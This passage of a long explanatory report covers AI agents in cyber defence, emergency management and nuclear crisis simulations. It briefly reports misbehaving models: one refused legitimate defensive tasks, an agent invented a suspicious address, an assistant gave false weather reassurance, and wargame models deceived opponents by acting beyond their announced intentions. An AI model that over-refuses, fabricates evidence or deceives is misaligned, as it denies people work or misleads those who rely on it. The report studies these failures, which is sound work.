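| Divided system, Tsegai and colleagues | 19 | 12 | About 60% |
| AWS agent (vendor), Begimher and colleagues | 19 | 266 | About 7% |

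The second row has the highest share of real alarms but is the worst result for security, because it misses 8 of the 20 intrusions. The third row also shows why a test score may not carry over to a live network. In the original test, 18 per cent of all alerts came from the attack, and 95 per cent of the alerts that the divided system passed on were real. If only 2 per cent of all alerts were real, the same error rates would mean that more than a third of the alerts it passed on were false.

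All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web server scanning, an early and conspicuous stage of an intrusion. The divided system missed four of the other five. It did better on a second recorded attack that went as far as data theft, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms, but so few alerts are weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with the quieter stages of an intrusion.

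At 11 cents each, investigating the 1,020 alarms would cost about $110 a day. Investigating all 1,000,000 events would cost about $110,000, so agents usually work from alarms that cheaper software has raised. Agents are also much weaker without an alarm to start from. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025, since updated) describes a 2026 benchmark by Chona and colleagues in which frontier models failed badly at finding malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints.

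### When to contain automatically

Cutting off a machine prevents a loss if an intruder is there and causes one if not. Automatic containment is therefore worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the intrusion is real, L is the loss that containment would prevent, and C is the cost of a wrongful cut-off. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) likewise treats triage as a matter of unequal costs, since a missed attack and a needless investigation do different amounts of harm.

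If an alarm from the invented network has p = 0.02 and containment would prevent a loss of £500,000, the left side is £10,000. All the sums of money here are also invented.

- Isolating an office workstation wrongly costs £2,000. The right side is 0.98 × £2,000 = £1,960, so the agent should isolate it.
- Isolating a hospital server wrongly costs £200,000. The right side is 0.98 × £200,000 = £196,000, so the agent should leave it connected and call a person.

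Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability at which acting makes sense, C ÷ (L + C). This is about 0.4 per cent for the workstation and 29 per cent for the server. Investigating the server alarm can therefore change whether isolation makes sense. If the divided system passes on the alarm, p rises to about 60 per cent, which is high enough to justify isolation. If the AWS agent passes it on, p is only about 7 per cent, which is still too low.

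An organisation that applied the rule mechanically would isolate about 1,000 healthy workstations a day, at a cost of £2 million. The rule would also prevent £10 million of losses, so it is worthwhile on paper, but few employers would accept it when an investigation costs pennies. The rule also compares acting now with never acting. If an analyst can look at the alarm within ten minutes, L should include only the damage an intruder could do in those ten minutes. That may be almost nothing if the intruder is slow, but an attacker with agents could do a great deal.

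The value of p is hard to estimate, and a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. In a system built by Tsegai and colleagues, the evidence-gathering part was 95 per cent confident that seven logins to one mailbox were an attack, but they were harmless and the final stage overruled it. A better estimate would come from the agent's record on similar alarms, which an organisation has only if it checks a sample of them, including ones the agent closed. The value of C can be just as hard to estimate, since a hospital would have to put a value on delayed treatment.

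Sending every alarm to a person can also cause a team to miss real attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a team that can review between 12 and 100 per cent of alarms. Full review cuts the probability that a false alarm leads to action from 0.126 to 0.007, but it also lowers the probability of detecting a real attack from 0.971 to 0.885, because analysts in the model recognise only 90 per cent of the attacks they look at. The exact numbers depend on that assumption, but any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes will reject some correct alarms.

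### Agents alongside working analysts

Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months inside the university's security operations centre, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an agent that could search the centre's systems but not change them. For the last four months they offered it to experienced staff, and six analysts used it on 108 alerts. The analysts reused all or part of the agent's text in 91 per cent of their closing reports. They kept its verdict in 67 per cent of cases and its recommended action in 69 per cent.

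The staff trusted the agent's evidence more than its judgement, often with good reason. Of the 40 alerts that the agent labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same tunnelling service, which looks odd in a log but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the agent had no way to look it up. In another case, the agent made up a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from.

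Analysts used the agent on only three alerts in the first four weeks, although its text was accurate. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of each lookup so that analysts could check its claims quickly. In the last four weeks of the deployment, staff used it on almost half of all alerts.

The researchers estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30 to 50 per cent of their time. This is their weakest result, because it compares recorded times with the analysts' own guesses of how long the work would take by hand, and one of the three was not clearly faster. Analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent, and no outsider checked whether the final verdicts were right. The study shows that professionals found the agent useful, but it does not show that the agent helped them catch more intruders.

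Controlled trials can measure speed and accuracy better, but the two largest come from a vendor. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's agent for sorting emails that staff have reported as suspicious. He randomly divided 167 outside analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts and reasons, and the third received the emails in an order set by the agent without knowing about it. Analysts who saw the verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those who worked without the agent.

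That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in Bono's collection, but its accuracy on Microsoft's larger internal samples was about 80 per cent. At that accuracy the gain falls to about 5 times, or about 3 times if a fifth of the emails are malicious. Most of the gain comes from closing every email the agent clears, with no analyst reading it. The analysts in the trial did read those emails, so Bono calculated this effect afterwards. He argues that having people recheck them would add little, because analysts tend to accept a wrong all-clear. Even at 80 per cent accuracy, the analysts with the agent caught about as many of the malicious emails as those without it, in much less time.

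*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a second Microsoft trial, in which 162 administrators worked on four tasks in managing the rules on who may sign in to which systems. Those with an agent were 48 per cent more accurate and, at equal accuracy, 43 per cent faster. Managing these rules helps to prevent intrusions, so the trial provides little evidence about detecting them.

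### Longer investigations and cleaning up

Agents have become better at piecing together an intrusion from logs. The best model scored 0.606 out of 1 on *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), a set of 7,542 questions about attacks on a test network run on Microsoft's cloud. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on 31 questions from a public competition in which analysts investigate a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9 per cent, and two versions of GPT-5.6 scored about 92 per cent.

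The two tests are not comparable, and the newer scores overstate the models' ability because the competition dates from 2017 and its answers are on the internet. When Kassianik and colleagues took away the logs and all other tools, Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 50 per cent from the questions alone. Claude Fable 5 scored only 14.6 per cent that way and 88.4 per cent with tools, which is better evidence of investigative skill. Safeguards against misuse led Fable 5 to refuse at some point in 5 of its 93 defensive attempts.

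Cleaning up after an intrusion is harder. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which sells cloud services, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology attacked ten cloud machines and saved a copy of each disk. They gave the copies and alerts from a security product to agents running on 23 models, and asked for reports and a repair plan. Three AI models graded the results against 280 points that experts had written. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4 per cent. No model found every problem and planned a repair for each on any of the ten machines.

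The agents dealt well with problems that an alert had flagged but often missed others. On average they found 75 per cent of the items relating to the intrusion itself, but only 59 per cent of the persistence mechanisms, which are changes an intruder makes to get back in later. Their plans tended to include the obvious first repair and leave out the rest. A team that relied on such a plan could declare the incident over while the intruder still had a way in. The agents only wrote plans, so the test did not measure the damage they might have done by carrying them out.

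All of these tests used older models than the two that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. Newer models would probably do better, but no public test of containment is yet as demanding as AISI's test of attack.

### Why defenders cannot use agents as freely as attackers

Dave Chismon argues in the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* that attackers get a clear signal of success, while defenders risk breaking the live systems they protect. This argument bears most directly on containment. The post begins with a maxim from Halvar Flake, a security researcher, that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. A defender's agent needs working code, as an attacker's does, but it also needs the agreement of everyone who depends on the system it is about to change. Chismon's examples, as Martin reports them, are a patch that takes down staff's remote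 access and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. He says some board members would see little difference between an attack that brings down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

Tsegai and colleagues could count the attacks missed in triage because they knew which alerts came from the attack. A real security team does not know this, and an intrusion that an agent wrongly dismisses may not be discovered for months, if ever. Agents and their developers therefore get little feedback on the errors that matter most.

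Kassianik and colleagues offer some evidence that extra spending also improves results by different amounts in attack and defence. On offensive puzzles, raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased the score of DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, from 76 to 86 per cent. In the defensive investigation, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent. GPT-5.5, however, gained more from extra spending in defence than in attack, partly because it had already solved most of the offensive puzzles cheaply.

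Chismon's argument is strong for actions that change a network but much weaker for work that only reads from it. When the university's agent went wrong, it wasted an investigation but broke nothing. Chismon accepts this distinction and suggests that organisations begin with tasks such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. For anything further, he proposes judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one workstation does well on most of these criteria, since it affects one person and someone can reconnect the machine in minutes, while a new firewall rule for a whole hospital does badly. Reach, impact, criticality and reversibility are in effect ways of estimating C in the containment rule without assigning it a number.

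Attackers are also constrained, because their agents make noise on a network that defenders can detect. Defenders can prepare by deciding which machines an agent may isolate and testing that reconnecting them works. These measures reduce the attacker's advantage but do not remove it, because attackers can experiment without anyone's permission.

### Cyber Shield

Cyber Shield, the NCSC's planned national network of defensive agents, would pair "red" agents that probe systems for weaknesses with "blue" agents that defend them. Both would work under the authority of the organisations that own the systems. The NCSC has automated some national defences before. The plan in its *Active Cyber Defence* included a service to take down malicious sites and a public-sector address service that can refuse to connect users to known malicious domains. These services follow fixed rules, whereas Cyber Shield's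 agents would have to choose what to do.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists the six functions that the NCSC set out in July 2026:

- AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use on live systems at scale
- agents that individual organisations control but that can communicate securely and take part in national operations
- agents that find and deal with vulnerabilities on their own, faster than people could
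- agents that share information between organisations as events happen, in order to detect and contain intruders
- automated national scanning of important British networks for exposed weaknesses
- automated measures that take effect nationwide, such as blocking known malicious domains

The scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC says some functions need significant progress in research. Blocking malicious domains has a precedent in the older programme. The first function is probably the hardest, since the others depend on it. Nationwide blocking would need particular care, because a mistake would affect every organisation at once and could affect services in other countries.

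The NCSC plans to identify weaknesses first and move towards automated repair later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. It will test with defenders in government and critical industries before trying to create commercial products. The Record notes that the July plan contains no timetable. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that, two months earlier, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, had said the system would be operational within five years. She named energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance among the sectors it would protect.

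Practitioners welcomed the idea but doubted that organisations could put it into practice. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio says that old equipment and slow patching would keep defence well below "true machine speed", however capable the agents were. He also doubts that public bodies can afford to run AI on this scale. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, asks whether anyone will act on a national scanner's findings or whether they will "disappear into the abyss". His concern seems justified, given the backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing.

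Michael Jepson, who tests companies' defences for CybaVerse, thinks an agent would not flag many of the weaknesses he usually finds, because they are failures of process. These weaknesses are poor passwords, badly enforced login checks, misconfigured systems and teams that cannot see what is happening on their own networks. He seems too pessimistic about misconfigured systems, which automated scanners can often find, but his warning about the rest is fair. A blue agent can search only the logs that an organisation keeps, and in the triage tests agents readily mistook missing records for a sign that all was well.

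## Warning, dispatch and relief in civil emergencies

Emergency agencies use AI to forecast floods, assess damage from aerial photographs and help emergency call handlers. Nearly all of this is decision support, and agents appear mostly in research. The evidence of benefit is strongest for forecasting and weaker for sending help and warning the public.

| Step | Example | Status | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
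| Forecasting | Google's river flood model | Deployed | Decision support |
| Forecasting | Wildfire agents that look up map data | Research | Agent |
| Shared picture | Damage assessment from drone images | Used after two hurricanes in 2024 | Decision support |
| Shared picture | Software that sorts disaster reports | Research | Decision support |
| Emergency calls | Help for call-takers, such as transcription | In use or on trial at some US centres | Decision support |
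| Crews and supplies | Matching requests for help with resources | In development | Decision support |
| Crews and supplies | Planning with several disaster tools | Simulated tests | Agent |
| Public warning | Drafting alerts | Research and informal use | Decision support |
| Public warning | Sending alerts to mapped zones | Deployed | Fixed automation |

### Forecasting

The clearest gain is in forecasting river floods. Older forecasting models need years of measurements from each river, and many poorer countries have few gauges. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google model trained on records from thousands of gauges and tested on rivers excluded from the training data. Its forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were at least as reliable as the same-day estimates of Europe's Global Flood Awareness System.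 Google was already publishing the model's forecasts for more than 80 countries.

Five days is long enough to move people, livestock and medical supplies. But comparing the forecast with river records cannot show whether anyone received it or left in time. The model only predicts river flow, so it is not an agent.

Language models are much weaker at this kind of prediction. According to *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness* (2025), general-purpose models can describe how a wildfire behaves but struggle to forecast quantities such as the heat it gives off. The paper proposes a software layer that gives wildfire-response agents structured map data, so that their advice fits the terrain. It would make sense to leave the forecast to a specialised model and have the agent look up which roads, homes and hospitals lie in the fire's path.

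### Building a shared picture

After a river floods a town, information arrives from callers, drones, satellites, sensors and social media, and different agencies hold different parts of it. Software can already reduce some of the reading. A research tool described in Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) filters disaster, weather and humanitarian reports and sorts them into categories so responders can find the relevant ones quickly.

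In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini and colleagues (2025) report that drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene could review. They trained a model to assess building damage and used it in the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, where it assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. That time does not include flying the drones or deciding what to do about each damaged building.

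Emergency staff still combine the various feeds mostly by hand. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found 1,179 AI products that could help with emergency management. More of them monitor the situation than perform any other task, but most supply only one kind of feed, such as weather or satellite images, so staff have to buy several and combine the results themselves.

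An agent that could search all the feeds and point out where they conflict would fill a gap. It would also inherit their flaws, including missing reports from districts with poor phone coverage and forged content. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes one example, the AI-generated tsunami videos that spread during the Pacific alerts of July 2025.

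### Emergency calls

Many emergency call centres cannot fill their jobs, so they have a strong reason to want help. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* cites a survey of 1,379 staff at American centres in which 74 per cent reported open positions. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the AI in these centres as a decision-support tool that is being adopted gradually.

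A newer survey of 740 professionals found that 42 per cent of centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). That figure includes centres that were only piloting or evaluating AI, so fewer than 42 per cent rely on it. Respondents wanted centres to use AI first for transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Software that handled non-emergency calls by itself would be close to an agent, and it would need to be very good at noticing when a caller has an emergency.

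The best-controlled evidence on call handling predates today's language models. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Copenhagen in which software listened to 169,049 emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software suspected a cardiac arrest in 5,242 calls, and dispatchers saw an alert in a random half of these.

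Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1 per cent of the confirmed cardiac arrests, against 90.5 per cent for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Although the software alone caught more cardiac arrests than unaided dispatchers (85.0 against 77.5 per cent), its alerts did not clearly help them. Only 654 of the 5,242 suspected cases, about one in eight, were confirmed. Cardiac arrests, like intrusions, are so rare that even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. A modern model might do better, but a dispatch centre would need a trial like this one to find out, since good accuracy on recorded calls did not guarantee better decisions by dispatchers.

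### Sending crews and supplies

Dispatchers and emergency managers then decide where to send ambulances, boats, fire crews and drinking water. There is little evidence that agents improve these decisions, and products that support them are scarcer than the size of the market suggests. Jensen and colleagues found many tools for spotting people with drones or thermal cameras, but few for the stage between rescue and medical care. Clearing debris and reopening roads, which can determine whether an ambulance gets through, are among the tasks with the fewest products.

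Most products also serve one organisation at a time, whereas relief usually involves many. Jensen and colleagues found only one product that helps organisations handling volunteers and donations to work together. *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026) describes a platform that the start-up Ready2Go is developing to fill part of this gap. Residents would register their medical and mobility needs before a disaster, and AI would help match requests for assistance with available resources. People who had never registered could be harder for such a system to find, which could make aid unequal.

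### Agents in simulated disasters

Researchers test agents on simulated disasters because real ones are rare and experimenting during them could harm victims. *DisasterBench* (2026) tests whether a model can arrange disaster-response tools into a workflow without seeing the correct structure. Many of the tools do similar things but need different inputs, and the model has to choose suitable ones, order them correctly and pass the right data between them. For example, a plan to map a flooded area and then count the buildings in it fails if the agent passes on the wrong area or runs the steps in the wrong order. The benchmark measures whether a plan would run, which is necessary for a useful agent but does not ensure that the plan would send help to the right place.

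Other studies use agents to stand in for the public. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency preparedness, each simulated resident has a personality and a record of earlier decisions. As a scripted emergency unfolds, residents can pass on what they have heard, or evacuate and leave the simulation. Each message reaches a random 70 per cent of residents, and in one version the software adds a misinformation warning to each message. Planners could use such a simulation to compare ways of releasing information, although the results depend on settings such as the 70 per cent reach.

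Making simulated people behave like real ones is much harder than making them sound convincing. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) compared simulated behaviour in a heatwave with a household survey conducted during the heatwave. Agents built on real data about behaviour and places were more realistic. According to the paper, small errors in simulating individual behaviour can add up to badly wrong estimates of how many people will need shelter.

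None of these tests shows that an agent would help in a real response. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still described whether language models can effectively support emergency management tasks as an open question. They say agentic tools could "in principle" help with planning, documentation and data integration, but that checking the tools' intermediate steps takes technical skill that some emergency offices lack.

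### AI-written public alerts

Drafting public alerts is one of the uses of AI that most interests emergency managers, largely because people write alerts badly. Bittle (2026) explains in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that officials tend to use jargon and leave out information they assume the public already has. They also write under pressure and in little space, since an alert to American mobile phones can contain at most 90 or 360 characters, depending on the type.

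Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with Emergency Alerts and Warnings* lists what a complete alert should contain: the sender, the hazard, the people and places at risk, the timing, and what people should do. All of this can fit in well under 360 characters, as in this invented example: "Hill County Fire, 3:56 PM: Wildfire moving south toward Oak Park. If you live between Oak Road and the river, get ready to leave now."

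Guidehouse, a consultancy, gave a language model instructions covering these elements, along with example alerts at each permitted length and data on local hazards. It also tested whether the model would detect that an official had left something out. Detecting omissions may be the model's most valuable ability, since a missing location is easier to overlook at night than a clumsy sentence. A model is a poor choice for enforcing the character limit because ordinary software can count characters without error.

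Researchers are also training models to write warnings. *CrisiText* (2025) introduces a dataset built from descriptions of past crises. It breaks each crisis into a chain of events and pairs each event with a warning written to expert guidelines. Each warning comes with three deliberately worse versions, so that a model can learn the difference. To check the dataset, four people compared good and bad versions of 30 messages, and two experts did the same for 50 messages each. These checks test whether the good messages are better than ones designed to be bad. A trial against alerts that officials wrote in real emergencies would be better evidence on whether to use such a model.

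AI translation could help emergency alerts reach people they now miss because of language. The US weather agency began using AI in 2023 to translate forecasts and warnings into Spanish and Chinese, but its National Weather Service stopped translating for a time in 2025, according to reports listed in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026). Officials cannot check translations into languages they do not speak, so they could issue an evacuation order without noticing an error in it.

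Early evidence suggests the public would accept AI-written alerts. Researchers at the University of Texas who built a multilingual alert bot found that people often thought AI-generated messages more credible than human-written ones (Texas Connect, 2025). One of them, Junfeng Jiao, thinks this is partly because younger people are more inclined to see technology as neutral. But people may find a message credible and still not leave home. *To Run or Not to Run* describes an experiment closer to the real decision, in which 420 people from a disaster-prone community see a hurricane evacuation notice from an AI or a human source, with or without a mistake.

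Trust in a message is useful only if the message is right. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, an emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the county. He published the graphic, which was wrong. Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who told Bittle the story, says the AI did what the manager wanted. If people find AI messages more believable than human ones, they will also be more likely to believe such mistakes.

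Members of the public can also ask a chatbot whether they are in danger. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested an assistant built on Claude, using 69 cases based on real National Weather Service alerts and 32 with no alert. The assistant gave advice with and without access to the alerts.

With access to alerts, the assistant never wrongly suggested that conditions were calm. Without access, it did so in 26 of the 69 alert cases. Telling it to disclose that it could not see alerts did not help. It still wrongly suggested calm in 31 of the 69 cases, and the difference could be due to chance. It did this by implying that conditions were normal, never by denying that there was an alert. The security agents in the triage tests similarly treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong.

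Giving the assistant access to alerts with only neutral instructions created the opposite problem, as it raised some alarm in 87.5 per cent of the cases without an alert. With its usual, more careful instructions, it raised none, and it gave no false reassurance in the 66 alert cases counted. However, 66 cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 5.5 per cent, and the results are also less certain because one person labelled all the responses. Fadurudeen reports that such systems can mistake the weather service's test messages for real alerts, which could frighten many people if the system sent its own warnings.

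### The Los Angeles false alert of January 2025

On 9 January 2025, while several wildfires were burning in Los Angeles County, staff sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the new Kenneth Fire. It went to almost every phone in a county of nearly 10 million people. This is the best-documented recent false alert, and although no AI agent took part, an agent would have to avoid the same failure.

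In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) describes how such an alert normally goes out. Commanders at the fire decide which areas to warn, using a shared map of standard zones. Staff at the emergency operations centre write the message and select the zones in Genasys software, which sends the alert through a federal system to phones. CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles* adds that an algorithm uses data on population, hazards and escape routes to draw the alert areas. The head of the county's emergency office told reporters that alerts go out automatically. He may have meant delivery to phones inside the area, since the letter says people request and issue the alert.

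Staff had chosen the right area for the alert, but the federal system never received that selection. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) reports that Genasys, whose software they used, thinks a network disruption was to blame. The software did not warn staff that the area was missing, so the alert went to the whole county. Staff cancelled it in under three minutes and sent a correction 20 minutes later.

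The wording made matters worse. The message, quoted in Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025), said there was an evacuation warning "in your area". If it had named the place, people 30 miles away could have worked out that the warning was not for them. The county has since added the date and time to its templates.

Phones kept receiving old alerts for days afterwards. The county's letter attributes this to mobile phone equipment that lost power and came back on. Garcia's report, published six weeks later, attributes it to overloaded networks, alerts without unique identifiers and alerts set to last too long.

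KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* says officials broadly agreed that the false alert damaged public trust and made later alerts less credible. This is their judgement rather than a measured effect, but there are similar signs elsewhere. In Carnation, Washington, where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and check whether an alarm was real. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (2026), a study of earthquake alerts on phones, found that alerts arriving before the shaking raised people's trust and late ones reduced it.

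The county cannot protect that trust simply by sending fewer alerts. Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* reports that during the Eaton Fire, a day or so earlier, people in west Altadena received no evacuation alert until the fire had burned through their neighbourhood, where all 17 deaths happened. The head of Genasys said its system was working at the time. Genasys also claims, in ABC News' *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*, that its software cut the time to issue an alert from 40–60 minutes to 6, "likely saving hundreds of lives". The time saving is plausible, because staff used to draw areas by hand and move files between systems, but the number of lives saved is a guess by a company under criticism.

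Genasys could not reproduce the fault, but it changed the program to warn staff when an alert is about to go to the whole county. The same check would work on an alert drafted by an agent, and it does not require anyone to understand why the area went missing.

### What slows adoption

Emergency managers have many AI products to choose from but struggle to use them, which Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) calls an adoption gap. Fragmented data is a large part of the problem. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins of the International Association of Emergency Managers told Daftari that organisations often work in silos and that nobody gets a complete picture of an incident. An AI agent has the same difficulty because it can search only the systems connected to it.

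Replacing those systems is slow and expensive. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster relief in the United States, estimated that rebuilding parts of its crisis management system would cost $16–25 million and take 24 to 36 months. It decided instead to move the system to a cloud service run by Juvare, an established supplier. The decision, approved in February 2026, was not a purchase of AI agents, but Daftari sees it as typical of agencies that would rather connect their existing systems than replace them. FEMA also avoided a rebuild during which the AI tools it might want to connect would have changed completely.

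Cloud services can fail in a disaster because they depend on an internet connection. Jensen and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the products they examined need a continuous connection and only 10 per cent work fully offline. A flood that brings down the phone network could therefore make most of these products unusable. Connecting a product to an agency's other systems takes technical expertise in 62 per cent of cases, and only 15 per cent of products work straight away. Most suppliers do not publish prices, and 68 per cent do not advertise round-the-clock technical support.

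Small emergency management offices find it hardest to adopt AI. Many have one full-time employee or none, and offices serving more than 500,000 people are over twice as likely to have access to AI as those serving fewer than 50,000. *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (Foubert, Park and colleagues, 2026) also reports staff shortages, shrinking budgets and very expensive products. States could share their tools, but only 3 per cent of state emergency offices provide AI to local or tribal ones.

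Training takes time that agencies may not have. OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that Los Angeles County signed its expanded contract with Genasys in November 2024 and had only four staff members trained on the new software when the fires began in January. An independent review, summarised by Los Angeles County, also found that the county's evacuation policies were outdated and unclear about who was responsible for issuing warnings. An agent would not have solved that problem, because someone would still have had to decide whose instructions it should follow.

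Official adoption figures probably miss much informal use. Bittle reports that most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread in state and local offices. A ban that people ignore may be worse than a supervised trial, because nobody checks the results, as with the hurricane graphic in Alabama.

Some of the caution is justified. Flynn-Nevins warns that suppliers often demonstrate their products using controlled scenarios and clean data. Almost three-quarters of the products in the RAND study have documented use at several sites, but the study did not test their performance. Jensen and colleagues want an independent body to evaluate products for emergency managers, as consumer organisations do for household goods. That body could first test how products handle losing their network connection halfway through an alert,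 which may be what went wrong in Los Angeles.

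## Advising leaders in international crises

In a confrontation between states, leaders rely on staff who gather information, list possible responses and estimate how the other side will react. AI models could help with all of this work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But leaders base their decisions on the options and assessments that reach them, so a model can influence a decision without making it. Most of the public evidence comes from simulations, many of them about nuclear weapons.

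### How models could help a leader's staff

AI could save leaders time by summarising intelligence when missiles may be on their way and there is very little time to decide. Advocates quoted by Lawfare say AI can pick out threats from a mass of data faster than people can. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that faster warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. However, AI warning systems could also produce false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. Nuclear attacks are even rarer than network intrusions, so nearly every alarm would be false. Slovic and Lin (2026) also warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify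 their blind spots.

A model can also generate options. The most valuable might be a face-saving way out that tired officials have overlooked, but models may be poor at finding these. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that the texts from which models learn strategy contain much about threats and resolve but little about ending a war or accepting a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

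Simulating an adversary lets officials test a plan against an opponent who does not share their assumptions. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. Each turn, the model had to weigh Russia's priorities, institutional pressures and the risk of escalation before responding.

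A model playing Russia may respond plausibly but differently from how Russia would. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models can capture how strange real people are. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe Napoleonic wargames in which the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

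Rehearsing decisions in a wargame lets leaders make mistakes without harming anyone. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) gives the example of Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be controlled. Such games take a lot of work to prepare. Panda and Reddie suggest using AI models to write the scenarios, draft answers to players' questions and look for patterns in the notes afterwards, none of which requires a model to imitate a leader's judgement.

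### A simulated nuclear crisis

The most widely reported experiment put models in the leaders' place. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The two states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one having more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

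In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, which the opponent would see, and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. After each turn the software adjusted the balance of territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won immediately.

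Payne also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being one to three steps more severe than the side taking it intended, and only that side knew the escalation was accidental.

Comparing the models' announcements with their actions showed how they bluffed. When Claude took minor actions, they matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Its more severe actions usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements in 75 per cent of all turns, and Gemini's in 50 per cent. The deception was aimed at opponents in a game that encouraged it, so it is not evidence that a model would deceive the leader it was advising.

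The models never chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved making concessions or surrendering. The most conciliatory action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of cases. This is a considerable retreat for a side that has advanced, so the models did sometimes back down.

Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. For actions at least as severe as a limited nuclear strike, Payne gives two lower figures, 18 and 14 per cent.

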